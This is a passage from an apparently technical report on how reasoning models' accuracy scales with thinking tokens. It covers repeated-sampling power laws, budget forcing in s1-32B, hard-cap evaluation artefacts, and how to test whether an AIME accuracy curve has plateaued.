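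The hardest problems account for the difference. Suppose the values of $p$ are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average failure rate after $k$ attempts is then $1/(k+1)$, which is 50% after one attempt, 9% after ten and 1% after a hundred. On a single problem with $p = 50\%$, the failure rate also starts at 50% but falls to 0.1% after ten attempts. In the mixed set, the easy problems are soon solved, and the remaining failures come from problems with a tiny $p$. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that the average follows a power law with exponent $b$ if the density of problems near $p = 0$ behaves like $p^{b-1}$, and that, under mild conditions, no other distribution produces a power law.

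A power law with a small exponent closely resembles a log-linear curve, because $k^{-b}$ is close to $1 - b \ln k$ as long as $b \ln k$ is small. Suppose $b = 0.1$ and the share of problems with a success chance $p$ below $x$ is $x^{0.1}$. This is a very hard exam, on which 63% of problems have a $p$ below 1% and 40% have one below 1 in 10,000. Average success is 9% after one attempt, 25% after ten, 40% after 100, 52% after 1,000 and 62% after 10,000. The first two tenfold increases in attempts add about 15 points each, so an evaluator who stopped at 100 would report a straight line, but the next two add 12 and 10.

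With only 30 problems, the pattern must eventually end. Once the number of attempts is well past $1/p$ for the hardest problem the model can solve, the remaining failures decline exponentially, or the curve flattens if the model can never solve the rest. It is hard to know in advance which will happen, because a model has a 61% chance of failing 100 times in a row on a problem with $p = 0.5\%$, and those results would look the same as if the problem were impossible. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore estimate the distribution of $p$ and calculate the curve from it, instead of extending the curve itself. On synthetic data with a known answer, this cut the relative error in the exponent to about a tenth.

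Training also changes the mix of easy and hard problems. *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026) analyses a simple mathematical model in which training removes very hard problems, which changes how much repeated attempts help. In that model, it is best to use compute for training until the gains from training level off, and for extra attempts after that.

In *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues compared one long run with a series of fresh attempts in two evaluations of agents, models that work through a task in many steps using software tools. Average success rose in a straight line with the log of the token budget. The number of tokens needed to solve a given task varied less between runs than it would if each run were a series of independent attempts, so individual tasks had steeper curves, closer to a threshold. Jorgensen and colleagues modelled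 each task with its own S-curve. They also found that forecasting from older models is limited because it is hard to predict which new tasks a new model will solve.

### Tokens and human working time

The threshold model doesn't explain why thresholds should spread over several decades in the first place. One answer is that some tasks simply contain much more work than others. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) compared the fewest tokens that any agent had needed to solve a task with the time the task takes a skilled person. AISI's *More compute, more capability* covers 211 software-engineering tasks collected by METR, a research group that measures AI capabilities, and 78 of AISI's own cybersecurity challenges. It doesn't cover mathematics. The minimum number of tokens grew roughly as a power of human time:

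$$\text{minimum tokens} \propto (\text{human time})^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha \approx 0.7 \text{ to } 1.0$$

A task that takes a person ten times as long therefore needs between five and ten times as many tokens. AISI suggests this helps explain the smooth benchmark curves, since "each larger budget reaches another slice of tasks". In separate cyber tests, AISI found that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points.

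If human times are evenly spread on a log scale, a power law makes the token thresholds evenly spread on a log scale too. Suppose a benchmark's tasks take people from 1 minute to 1,000 minutes, with a third in each tenfold range. If $\alpha = 1$, the score rises 33 points for each tenfold increase in tokens. If $\alpha = 0.7$, the thresholds are closer together and the score rises 48 points. In both cases the straight line comes from the spread of task lengths, and the model might need no more tokens per hour of human work on long tasks than on short ones.

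AISI's round figures don't match its exponent very well. It puts a one-minute task at thousands of tokens, an hour-long task at millions and a week's work at billions. Going from a minute to an hour multiplies the human time by 60 and the tokens by 1,000, which implies an exponent of about 1.7. The round figures may describe typical runs rather than the successful runs that used the fewest tokens. The fit also leaves out every task that no agent solved within its budget, and those tasks probably need the most tokens. AISI notes that the scatter around the trend is large and that human time is an imperfect measure of difficulty.

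For contest mathematics, the nearest equivalent is in *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), which used problems from the American Mathematics Competitions, the earlier round that leads to the AIME. The smaller gpt-oss model wrote longer answers to problems that people found harder, at low, medium and high effort, and was less likely to get those problems right. The result can't supply an exponent for the AIME, because the paper measured difficulty by how people performed rather than how long they took, and its token counts were averages rather than minimums. It does suggest that thresholds rise with human difficulty in mathematics too.

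For a few simple problems, theory rules out short chains. Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning About Reasoning*, studied an idealised language model that can pass only a limited amount of information forward each time it writes a token. They proved that such a model needs a number of reasoning tokens at least proportional to the length of the input to tell whether a string has more ones than zeros, or whether a path joins two points in a network. The proof constructs pairs of inputs that have different answers but that the model can't distinguish at any step of a short chain, so it must get one of them wrong. In tests on these problems, GPT-5.2's token use grew about linearly with the size of the input, and models did much worse on budgets that were too small. AIME problems are all a few sentences long, so input length can't explain why some are harder than others, but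 the amount of work they require could.

### Larger tasks also fail more often

The threshold model assumes that a sufficient budget guarantees success. Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, found something less tidy. They tested five models from 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, all trained to imitate DeepSeek's R1, on four tasks whose size they could control: adding numbers, checking brackets, judging whether a string has an even number of ones, and finding an item in a list. Sizes ranged from 2 items to 500, with 100 examples at each size. The chance of success fell exponentially with the size $n$:

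$$p(n) = p_\infty + (p_0 - p_\infty)\, e^{-n/\nu}$$

Here $p_0$ is the success rate on the smallest imaginable task, $p_\infty$ is the rate it falls to on very large tasks, and $\nu$ is the scale of task size over which it declines. On addition, $\nu$ was about 26 numbers for the smallest model and 364 for the largest. A constant risk of a mistake at each step would produce the same decline if the smallest model made a mistake on average once every 26 numbers and the largest once every 364.

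Correct answers also grew longer with the size of the task. On the list task, doubling the size made them 43% to 48% longer. Larger models solved bigger tasks but didn't consistently use fewer tokens to do so.

On a large task, then, a model needs more tokens and has more chances to go wrong while it writes them. A bigger budget removes only the first obstacle. If slips are common and the model doesn't catch them, its success rate on a hard problem will level off below 100% however many tokens it has, and the average over an exam will level off too. (Laber and colleagues cut chains off at 75,000 tokens and marked unfinished ones wrong, so some of the decline on the largest tasks may come from the cap.)

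Newer models differ in how much more they write as the work grows. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) gave models logic puzzles that required longer and longer deductions. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote only modestly more as the puzzles got deeper and stayed under 20,000 output tokens at every depth, whereas Qwen3.5 kept writing more. A token threshold therefore depends on both the problem and the model.

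### The dispute over brute force

One reading of the log-linear curves is that the method is inefficient. The philosopher Toby Ord pointed out in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* that the straight lines in OpenAI's o1 announcement mean exponentially more compute for linear gains in accuracy. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), he called exponentially rising cost "the characteristic signature of brute force", the pattern produced by trying the most basic approach over and over.

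Ord's essay compared OpenAI's plot with the repeated-sampling curves from *Large Language Monkeys*, which also look straight between about 20% and 80%, and concluded that the shape of a curve can't show whether o1 works by brute force. Ord guessed that o1 does better than brute force, though OpenAI's data gave little evidence either way. A steeper slope or a higher plateau would be better evidence. As an example of a steeper slope, Ord cited alpha-beta pruning, which lets game-playing programs skip lines of play that can't affect the result. This halves the exponent in the computation needed to search ahead and so doubles the slope on a log axis. Ord asked developers to plot their models alongside brute force and human performance.

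When ARC Prize compared o1 with Ryan Greenblatt's GPT-4o experiment, it also argued that any search will show accuracy rising with the log of compute as long as something outside the model can recognise a right answer. It added that beating ARC Prize puzzles this way would take over 100 million candidate programs per puzzle. Greenblatt's method, described in *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*, gained about 3 points each time the number of programs doubled. At that rate, accuracy would rise from the 43% that ARC Prize reports for 2,048 programs to 75.7% at nearly four million programs per puzzle.

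OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on the ARC-AGI puzzles in December 2024 with six samples per puzzle. Using 1,024 samples raised the score to 87.5%, a gain of about 5 points for each tenfold increase in samples. It also raised the cost per puzzle from $26 to $4,560, while a person would solve one for about $5. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), which sets out the view of the puzzles' creator, François Chollet, states that the results "aren't just the result of applying brute force compute" and that more compute for GPT-4 could not have matched them, though Chollet is sometimes cited as dismissing o3 as brute force. He guessed that o3 searches among possible chains of thought, guided by a learned model, which the article describes as powerful but expensive.

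Greenblatt proposed the second reading in Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* (February 2026). A rising token bill can mean that models are doing larger tasks, which would also cost more if people did them, or that models are using more compute relative to the human cost of the same task. Greenblatt calls only the second case "inference scaling", because a developer can raise spending relative to human cost only so far before people become cheaper. If a model takes on tasks twice as long for twice the money, its cost per hour of human work hasn't changed. Greenblatt expected each model's costs to rise in proportion to human costs up to some task length, after which each further gain would need much more compute. He suspected that most progress in 2025 had come from extending that proportional range to longer tasks. The post illustrates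 the idea with charts of invented data.

Ord replied in the comments that METR's data looked even better than this early on. For some models, the length of task they could complete seemed to grow as the fifth power of compute or faster. But the most economical operating point was also getting more expensive from one model to the next, even per hour of human work. Greenblatt answered that METR's curves come from cutting agents off early, so they understate what an agent could do on a small budget, as hard caps do on the AIME. Ord accepted the point. Understating performance on small budgets can make the early part of a curve look steeper than it is.

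On the AIME, the two readings describe different parts of the same curve. When a larger budget lets a model finish a problem that would take a contestant 40 minutes rather than five, the extra tokens go toward extra work. When the model writes more on a problem it could already solve, as Sun and colleagues saw at higher effort settings, its cost rises relative to the human cost with no gain in accuracy. Neither use is expensive yet by human standards. At the price used earlier in this report, a 100,000-token chain costs 4 dollars, while 12 minutes of a tutor's time at 50 dollars an hour costs 10. A chain ten times as long would cost 40 dollars.

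A comparison like the one Ord asked for now exists, but it covers open-ended tasks, where answers can always get better, rather than exam problems. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) rated solutions on the Elo scale, which is used to rank chess players, and tracked how the ratings rose with the number of tokens. Agents gained quickly at first, then slowed until they did worse than independent attempts using the same number of tokens. Human contestants kept improving at an increasing rate. METR (2026) also draws agents' scores as flattening sooner than people's as spending grows, and considers this accurate for most tasks today.

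## Forcing a model to stop early or keep thinking

Most developers published their curves without explaining how they had varied the thinking budget. In January 2025, Muennighoff and colleagues released an open model, s1-32B, and a method for controlling the length of its chain of thought, called budget forcing. The method either cuts off the model's thinking at a set limit or makes it continue when it would otherwise stop. Their curve joins the results of both in a single line, but only forced extension tests whether extra thought helps.

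### Training s1-32B on 1,000 worked problems

Muennighoff and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model that answers without a long chain of thought. They gathered 59,029 questions from 16 sources, including old AIME papers, and had a Google reasoning model write a chain of thought and an answer for each. They dropped badly formatted questions and any that Qwen2.5 could already solve, then chose 1,000 of the remaining questions from 50 subject areas, favoring those with long chains of thought.

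Training took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips. The model learned to reproduce the 1,000 reasoning chains token by token, and its accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 26.7% to 50.0%. Only 53.6% of the solutions in the training data were correct. Muennighoff and colleagues kept the incorrect ones because they wanted the model to learn the process of reasoning rather than the answers.

The model learned when to stop by imitation and was never rewarded for stopping at a good moment, so forced extension could plausibly help it more than it would help a model that learned when to stop through reinforcement learning. Muennighoff and colleagues left that question open.

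### The two interventions

Forced extension works because a language model continues whatever text it is given, and a finished solution followed by "Wait" usually continues with a doubt or a second check. When the model is next about to stop, the software can insert the word again, up to a limit the researcher sets.

The paper illustrates this with the question of how many r's are in "raspberry". The model went through the word letter by letter, counted two and tried to stop. After the inserted "Wait", it reread the question, counted again and got three.

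Capping a model's thinking can even raise accuracy slightly. With a limit of about 30,000 tokens, s1-32B solved two more of the 500 contest problems in MATH500 and two more of the 198 questions in GPQA than it did without one. The model sometimes got stuck in an endless loop, and the cap let it finish with a guess.

### Control, scaling and performance

Muennighoff and colleagues proposed three measures for comparing ways of setting the budget. Each measure uses a set $A$ of test runs on the same exam at different budgets. A run that uses $a$ thinking tokens has accuracy $f(a)$.

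Control is the share of runs that stay within the limits the researcher asked for:

$$\text{Control} = \frac{1}{|A|} \sum_{a \in A} \mathbf{1}(a_{\min} \le a \le a_{\max})$$

Scaling is the average slope between every pair of runs:

$$\text{Scaling} = \frac{1}{\binom{|A|}{2}} \sum_{\substack{a, b \in A \\ b > a}} \frac{f(b) - f(a)}{b - a}$$

Performance is the highest accuracy in any run:

$$\text{Performance} = \max_{a \in A} f(a)$$

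All three metrics need some care in interpretation. Software that cuts the chain at a limit automatically gets 100% for control. Scaling divides by token counts rather than their logarithms, so its value depends on the range of budgets. A model that gains 20 points for each tenfold increase in tokens gains about 6 points per thousand tokens between 1,000 and 2,000, but only 0.6 between 10,000 and 20,000. Performance is the highest of several noisy scores, which is usually somewhat lucky, so it tends to overstate what the best budget achieves.

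These are the results on the 2024 AIME:

| Method | Control | Scaling | Performance | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget forcing | 100% | 15 | 56.7% | 5 |
| Token limit stated in the prompt | 40% | −24 | 40.0% | 5 |
| Token limit in the prompt, with budget forcing | 100% | 13 | 40.0% | 5 |
| Limit on reasoning steps in the prompt | 60% | 3 | 36.7% | 5 |
| Limit on steps, with budget forcing | 100% | 6 | 36.7% | 5 |
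| Prompt to think briefly or at length | 50% | 25 | 36.7% | 2 |
| Resampling until a chain fits the limit | 100% | −35 | 40.0% | 5 |

Stating a token limit failed because the model couldn't count its tokens, even after being trained to. Limiting the number of steps failed because the model wrote longer steps and used about as many tokens as before. With resampling, accuracy fell as the thinking budget grew, probably because of the kind of attempt that comes out short.

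The table supports budget forcing as a way to control thinking length, but it is weaker evidence about accuracy. The prompt to think briefly or at length has the steepest slope, 25, but only from a single pair of runs. Methods that scored 36.7% and 40.0% differ by one problem. Budget forcing beat the next best method by five problems, which is harder to attribute to chance, but two of those five came from pushing the model past its stopping point. Without that push, s1-32B scored 50.0%, three problems ahead of the next best method.

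### The left and right halves of the s1 curve

The s1 plot combines two interventions in what looks like one rising trend. The points on the left come from increasingly large caps that stopped the model before it would have finished thinking. The last three points, on the right, come from preventing the model from ending its thinking two, four and six times. Muennighoff and colleagues acknowledge that their curve covers such a wide range of accuracy partly because scaling down works so predictably.

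Accuracy on the left half of the curve almost has to rise, because each larger cap lets more chains finish. An AIME solution often has no answer until its last few lines, so a model stopped halfway usually has to guess. Accuracy would rise even if the model wrote nothing unnecessary and gained nothing from rechecking, so the left half can't show that a model would benefit from thinking longer than it does without a cap.

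Muennighoff and colleagues made s1-32B keep thinking by blocking the end of its reasoning and inserting "Wait". With no extension, the model solved 15 of the 30 problems. It solved 16 after two insertions, and its best score was 17, or 56.7%. Accuracy had leveled off by six insertions, and they report that blocking the end too often sent the model into repetitive loops. Ghosal and colleagues later repeated "Wait" many more times and saw accuracy fall. The context window, the maximum amount of text the model can take in at once, also limits how long it can keep thinking.

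A gain of two problems is weak evidence that forced extension helps. Muennighoff and colleagues ran the model at temperature zero with one attempt per problem. If forced extension changed only two answers, and each change was as likely to hurt as to help, both changes would help 25% of the time. If it changed six, at least four would help 34% of the time. The paper calculates confidence intervals only for a different comparison, between training on 1,000 problems and training on all 59,000, where a gap of one AIME problem has a 95% interval from −13 to +20 points. The interval for forced extension should be narrower, because both scores come from the same model and largely the same reasoning chains, but it would still include zero.

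Muennighoff and colleagues also argued that lengthening one chain works better than voting among many, because a majority vote from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct was less accurate than s1-32B even with up to 64 answers. But s1-32B had 1,000 extra training examples, so this comparison mixes the effect of training with the effect of longer chains. They also tried parallel methods on s1-32B. A tree search, in which a second model scored partial solutions and 16 chains ran side by side, improved faster with compute than either voting or asking for more reasoning steps. When they asked for up to 512 steps, the response overran the context window on 12 of the 30 problems, and accuracy dropped sharply.

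### What a hard cap measures

*On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (Zeng, Hua and colleagues, September 2026) has much larger tables of capped scores, covering six models on the 2025 AIME with token limits from 1K (1,024 tokens) to 256K. The 256K limit was too high to affect any of the models.

| Model | 4K | 8K | 16K | 32K | 256K | Average tokens at 256K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
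| Gemini-3-Flash | 20.0% | 53.3% | 93.3% | 93.3% | 93.3% | 8,332 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0% | 16.7% | 56.7% | 83.3% | 86.7% | 16,463 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0% | 10.0% | 40.0% | 83.3% | 86.7% | 22,320 |
| Hunyuan 3 | 10.0% | 20.0% | 30.0% | 66.7% | 96.7% | 26,957 |
| Qwen-3.6-Plus | 0% | 0% | 10.0% | 56.7% | 90.0% | 30,755 |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 10.0% | 16.7% | 33.3% | 56.7% | 90.0% | 31,432 |

The 16K and 32K columns alone can mislead about how much each model gains from extra thought. Qwen-3.6-Plus solves 14 more problems when the limit doubles from 16K to 32K tokens, equivalent to 155 points per tenfold increase in the limit. Gemini-3-Flash scores the same at both limits because it finished every problem in under 16K tokens.

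In fact, Zeng and colleagues never cut off any model in this experiment. They ran each model once with the 256K limit and kept the responses. For each smaller limit, they marked every response longer than the limit as wrong and left the other marks alone. With $c_i$ equal to 1 if the full response to problem $i$ was right and 0 otherwise, and $T_i$ its length in tokens, the score at limit $B$ is

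$$\text{accuracy}(B) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i \, \mathbf{1}(T_i \le B)$$

This score can't fall as the limit rises, because a larger limit only adds finished responses to the count. The curve comes from one set of responses, so it shows how long the correct ones were, not what any model would have done with more or less thinking. For Qwen-3.6-Plus, 3 of the 27 correct responses fitted into 16K tokens, 14 more fitted into 32K, and the other 10 were longer.

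The token averages also point to a small flaw in the data. At the 8K limit, Qwen-3.6-Plus averages 7,919 tokens, which is the average if 29 responses hit the limit of 8,192 and one is empty. One of the model's three misses was therefore probably a failed request rather than a reasoning error.

Such tables are still useful to anyone who has to work within a limit. Hunyuan 3 solves one more problem than Gemini-3-Flash without a limit but 19 fewer with a 16K-token limit, so Gemini-3-Flash is the better choice for a buyer who needs answers within 16K tokens. Zeng and colleagues found that a model's usual response length was a better guide than its unlimited accuracy to how well it would hold up under a limit.

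Scores also depend on how unfinished responses are graded. Zeng and colleagues separately imposed a real limit of 2,048 tokens on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, without asking it for a final answer. It scored 10.0% on the AIME. Its responses averaged 2,048 tokens, so virtually all hit the limit, and the grader must have found three right answers in unfinished text. The score would have been zero under the rule used for the six larger models.

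One problem in the paper shows how much can depend on this. It asks for the number of pairs of integers $x$ and $y$ between −100 and 100 with

$$12x^2 - xy - 6y^2 = 0$$

The left side factors into $(4x - 3y)(3x + 2y)$, so each solution lies on one of two lines. The first line contains 51 integer points in the range and the second contains 67. Both include the origin, so there are 117 solutions in total. Qwen3-8B found the two lines early, then kept rechecking its cases until it had nearly used up its 8,192 tokens. It wrote 51 + 67 − 1 = 117, but reached the limit while restating the answer, after writing "11". The grader found no valid answer and marked the response wrong. Budget forcing would have appended the end marker at the limit and asked for the answer, and the model would very likely have given 117.

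A tight limit may reverse the order of a model's effort settings. Zeng and colleagues used a prompt that told closed models to think for at most 2,048 tokens. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 80.0% on the AIME at low effort, 56.7% at high and 43.3% at max, while its average response grew from 1,074 tokens to 1,556. Most likely, more responses hit an enforced limit at the higher effort settings. Something else also lowered the model's scores, though, since it scored only about 80% on the much easier MATH500 problems, where its responses were a few hundred tokens long.

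### Does the inserted word matter?

Muennighoff and colleagues compared four ways of extending a chain, blocking the end of thinking twice in each case.

| Inserted text | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extension | 50.0% | 93.0% | 57.6% |
| Nothing | 50.0% | 90.2% | 55.1% |
| "Alternatively" | 50.0% | 92.2% | 59.6% |
| "Hmm" | 50.0% | 93.0% | 59.6% |
| "Wait" | 53.3% | 93.0% | 59.6% |

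They concluded that "Wait" generally works best, but it leads by only one problem on the AIME and ties with "Hmm" on MATH500. On GPQA, all three words tie, each four questions ahead of no extension. Extending the thinking without inserting a word had the clearest effect in the table, with 14 fewer correct answers on MATH500 and five fewer on GPQA than no extension. A model that has just been kept from stopping seems to need some cue to use the extra thinking well.

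Ringel, Tolochinsky and Romano (2025) ran a better test in *Learning a Continue-Thinking Token for Enhanced Test-Time Scaling*, taking 64 samples per AIME problem instead of one. They wanted to find out whether a token trained to keep the model thinking would work better than an English word. They added a new token to the vocabulary and gave it the same initial embedding (the list of numbers that represents a token in the model) as "Wait". They then used reinforcement learning to adjust only the new token's embedding. The reward had one part for a correct answer and one for putting it in the required format. Training on 40,000 mathematics questions took about five days on eight chips for each model.

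They did this for three small models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1, and compared the results with those from fixed words. The table gives AIME accuracy with up to three forced continuations and a limit of 9,216 thinking tokens. The standard errors are between 0.4 and 0.9 points.

| Model and exam | No forcing | "Alternatively" | "Hmm" | "Wait" | Learned token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
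| Qwen-1.5B, 2024 | 23.9% | 23.5% | 24.5% | 23.9% | 24.1% |
| Qwen-1.5B, 2025 | 23.3% | 23.8% | 23.9% | 23.5% | 22.4% |
| Qwen-7B, 2024 | 46.1% | 46.5% | 47.2% | 47.2% | 46.8% |
| Qwen-7B, 2025 | 36.4% | 36.5% | 36.5% | 36.8% | 36.1% |
| Llama-8B, 2024 | 35.7% | 36.9% | 38.2% | 38.4% | 41.3% |
| Llama-8B, 2025 | 29.3% | 29.6% | 30.1% | 30.3% | 30.3% |

Averaged over the six rows, "Wait" added 0.9 points and "Hmm" added 1.0, so "Wait" showed no advantage over "Hmm". Each gain is less than a third of a problem on a 30-problem exam. Such small gains make a true gain of two full problems in the s1 experiment seem less likely, although s1-32B is a larger model with different training.

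The learned token did little better in most comparisons. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, Qwen-7B scored 44.9% on the 2024 AIME with no forcing, between 45.6% and 46.2% with the learned token, and between 45.6% and 46.5% with "Wait", with errors of about 0.8 points. Raising the limit to 9,216 tokens, with nothing inserted, brought the same model to 46.1%, so interrupting fewer chains was enough to get much of the possible gain.

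Llama-8B on the 2024 AIME is the exception. The learned token raised its accuracy by about 6 points, several times the standard error, and "Wait" raised it by 2.7. But on the 2025 exam, the learned token added only about 1 point. The error bars don't include variation due to which problems happen to be on an exam, and the difference between the two years suggests that this variation was considerable.

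The learned token helped far more on easier problems. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, it raised Llama-8B's accuracy from 78.4% to 93.8%. Ringel and colleagues suggest that it helps less on the AIME because the models already write long chains there, and because a modest improvement may not be enough to solve the next hardest problem. A chain that has nearly reached its limit also has little room left for a continuation. They cite a 2025 analysis by Guojun Wu, who also found that budget forcing brought inconsistent or minimal benefits on the AIME.

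Some apparent gains in accuracy come from better formatting. When Ringel and colleagues graded Qwen-1.5B on GSM8K with a program that looked only for correctly formatted answers, the learned token seemed to add 12 points. The gain shrank to 4 points when another language model checked the answers the program couldn't read, so the token had mainly taught the model to format its answers correctly. A strict grader could inflate the gains from forced extension in the same way.

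Continuing to think can also turn a correct answer into a wrong one. In one configuration, with Qwen-1.5B on the 2024 AIME, 2% of responses were right only with the learned token and 1% were right only without it. In most other configurations, both figures were 8% or 9%, which may be ordinary variation between two samples from the same model.

Where the word appears may matter more than which word is used. Zeng and colleagues looked at four places where a model wrote "Wait" unprompted in a single chain. The two early ones corrected real misreadings or slips, while the two later ones only added confusion or reopened steps the model had already confirmed, and the last used about 700 tokens. One chain is very weak evidence, but if the pattern is common, forced extension inserts "Wait" at the least promising place, after the model has already finished.

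Earlier work added tokens without asking the model for more written reasoning. Goyal and colleagues (2024) and Pfau and colleagues (2024) trained models on text with extra tokens inserted, then appended such tokens to the prompt at test time. The model does additional calculation for each extra token, even if the token has no meaning. In Ringel and colleagues' method, by contrast, the new token only prompts the model to write more, so any benefit has to come from what it writes next.

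### Training a model to work to a requested length

Under budget forcing, the model has no information about a cap until it reaches it. L1, a 2025 method by Pranjal Aggarwal and Sean Welleck, instead uses reinforcement learning to train a model to follow a length instruction in its prompt, such as "Think for 2,000 tokens." One version, L1-Exact, is trained to use the requested number of tokens, while another, L1-Max, treats that number as a maximum.

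A simplified reward for the exact version looks like this, with $c$ equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, $N$ the requested length, $T$ the actual length and $\alpha$ the size of the penalty:

$$\text{reward} = c - \alpha \, |N - T|$$

If missing the target by 1,000 tokens reduces the reward by 0.3, a right answer that takes 3,000 tokens when the prompt asked for 2,000 receives 0.7. A wrong answer of exactly the requested length receives 0. A model also loses reward for finishing early, whereas a simple per-token penalty always gives the shorter of two correct chains the higher reward. For the ceiling version, the penalty would apply only above $N$.

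A model trained this way can adapt its reasoning to its budget from the start. With 2,000 tokens, for example, it can look for a neat factorisation straight away and skip a third check of its cases.

Training a model to write shorter chains can greatly improve its accuracy on small budgets. Zeng and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with a new method that discourages low-value tokens once a chain runs over its budget. The retrained model scored 33.3% on the 2025 AIME with an average of 2,253 tokens. The original scored 10.0% when stopped at 2,048 tokens and 30.0% with a limit of 8,192. The lengths don't match exactly, because the retrained model could exceed 2,048 tokens on hard problems. Even so, stopping a model at a small budget can badly understate the accuracy it could reach on that budget with training.

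Zeng and colleagues also trained a version of L1 on Qwen3-0.6B, with requested lengths from 100 to 2,048 tokens. It scored 20.0% on the AIME with an average of 6,058 tokens, while the original model scored 16.7% with 7,291. The difference in accuracy is one problem. The trained model's average length was about three times the longest length requested in training, but the paper's standard test prompt doesn't request a length, so this result doesn't measure how well the model keeps to a budget.

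## Where the curves flatten

The accuracy curves for Gemini-3-Flash and s1-32B both reach a plateau, where a larger budget brings no measurable gain, but for different reasons. Gemini-3-Flash gained nothing on the AIME from a limit above 16K tokens because it had already finished every problem within that limit. The accuracy of s1-32B leveled off even though researchers forced it to keep writing.

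### Testing for a plateau

Suppose an evaluator tests a model at the two largest budgets on a curve, $B_1$ and $B_2$, with $K$ attempts at each of $n$ problems. The slope at the right edge, $b$, is the gain per decade between them, and its standard error is

$$\text{SE}(b) = \frac{1}{\log_{10}(B_2/B_1)}\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2}{nK}}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the average variance of a single attempt at a problem. The error covers only the luck of repeated attempts at the same problems, so it is a minimum.

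With 30 problems and 16 attempts at each, the 95% interval for the slope is ±17 points per decade if the two budgets differ by a factor of two, and ±5 if they differ by a factor of ten. This assumes that the model's chances of success are spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the problems, which makes $\sigma^2$ equal to 1/6. An evaluator who doubles the budget and sees no change therefore can't rule out a true slope of 15 points per decade, about three times what o1 gained from voting.

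An interval that includes zero is therefore poor evidence of a plateau. A better test is to choose the smallest slope that would justify a larger budget, say 5 points per tenfold increase, and call the curve flat only if the whole interval lies below it. If the measured gain is zero, meeting this standard takes 18 attempts per problem when the budgets differ by a factor of ten and nearly 190 when they differ by a factor of two.

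The start of a plateau is also hard to locate. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (Oladri, Mohamed and Jawahar, 2026) defines a minimum sufficient budget as the smallest one at which a model reaches 95% of its uncapped accuracy and stays there at all higher budgets. For a 7-billion-parameter model on 200 MATH problems, the estimate was 256 thinking tokens, but the 95% interval ran from 256 to 4,096. The cap applied only to the thinking stage, and the model could keep working in its answer, so 256 tokens may understate what it needed.

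### Fitting a ceiling to the curve

Another approach is to fit a formula that levels off. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling over Scaling*, use

$$F(N) = F_{\max}\left(1 - (1-p)^N\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of times the model generates an answer, either in parallel or by rethinking its previous answer, $p$ is the chance that one generation succeeds, and $F_{\max}$ is the ceiling. They place the start of the plateau where one more generation would add less than a threshold $\epsilon$:

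$$N^* = \left\lceil \frac{\ln\left(\epsilon / (F_{\max}\, p)\right)}{\ln(1-p)} \right\rceil$$

With a ceiling of 80% and a 30% chance per generation, the plateau starts at nine generations, where accuracy is 77% and a tenth generation would add less than the one-point threshold. Wang and colleagues tested the formula on the 2024 and 2025 AIME with two small models trained to imitate R1. They report that it predicted where accuracy leveled off.

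I would not use this definition for a curve on a log axis, though.

A log-linear curve that gains 20 points for each tenfold increase in generations also meets the threshold after nine generations, even though going from nine to 90 would add another 20 points. The formula also assumes the same success chance $p$ for every problem. If the chances are instead spread evenly from 0 to 1, the model solves 50% of problems in one attempt and 67% within two. Fitting the formula to those two figures gives a ceiling of 75%, but true accuracy reaches 91% after ten attempts and keeps rising.

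The formula can't produce a downturn, because it assumes that a model never abandons a right answer. It also counts a problem as solved if any generation is right, whereas Wang and colleagues' parallel experiments used a majority vote. And since $N$ counts whole generations, the fit doesn't show where accuracy plateaus as a single chain gets longer.

### Five causes that look alike

A flat right edge can have at least five causes, and each needs a further measurement to identify it.

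| Cause | Further measurement | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| The model has solved nearly the whole test set | Same budgets on a harder exam | Accuracy still rises there |
| The context window or token limit is full | Share of attempts that reach the limit | Many do, and a higher limit raises accuracy |
| The model stops by itself | Average tokens used at each budget | Use stays level while the allowance grows |
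| The chain has passed the trained length | Same test on copies trained with longer chains | The flat stretch starts later |
| The remaining problems are beyond the model | Many fresh attempts at each unsolved problem | None succeeds |

A curve can flatten for several reasons at once. A model might solve 24 problems easily, run out of tokens on three and have no chance on the other three.

### The AIME is nearly solved

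GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, scored 97% on both the 2026 AIME and the February 2026 round of the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament, according to *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026). The paper is by the team that runs MathArena, a site that tests models on recent mathematics problems.

Other leading models are just as close to the top. Vals AI's *AIME* (2026) combines the 2024 and 2025 exams, with eight runs on each. By April 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro led with 98.1%, and 12 models had scored above 95%. Vals AI gives token counts for 11 of the 12, ranging from 7,740 to 28,710 per problem. Token use therefore varied nearly fourfold among models whose accuracy differed by less than two problems out of 60. Vals AI no longer tests new models on the AIME, and MathArena has retired it too.

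When accuracy is already close to 100%, more thinking can't raise it much. Suppose ten times the budget halves a model's failure rate. A model that starts at 50% accuracy gains 25 points, but one that starts at 97% gains 1.5, which is less than half a problem on a 30-problem exam. An evaluator could detect that gain with about 25 attempts per problem at each budget, but it would come from only one or two problems, and another year's exam might have none like them.

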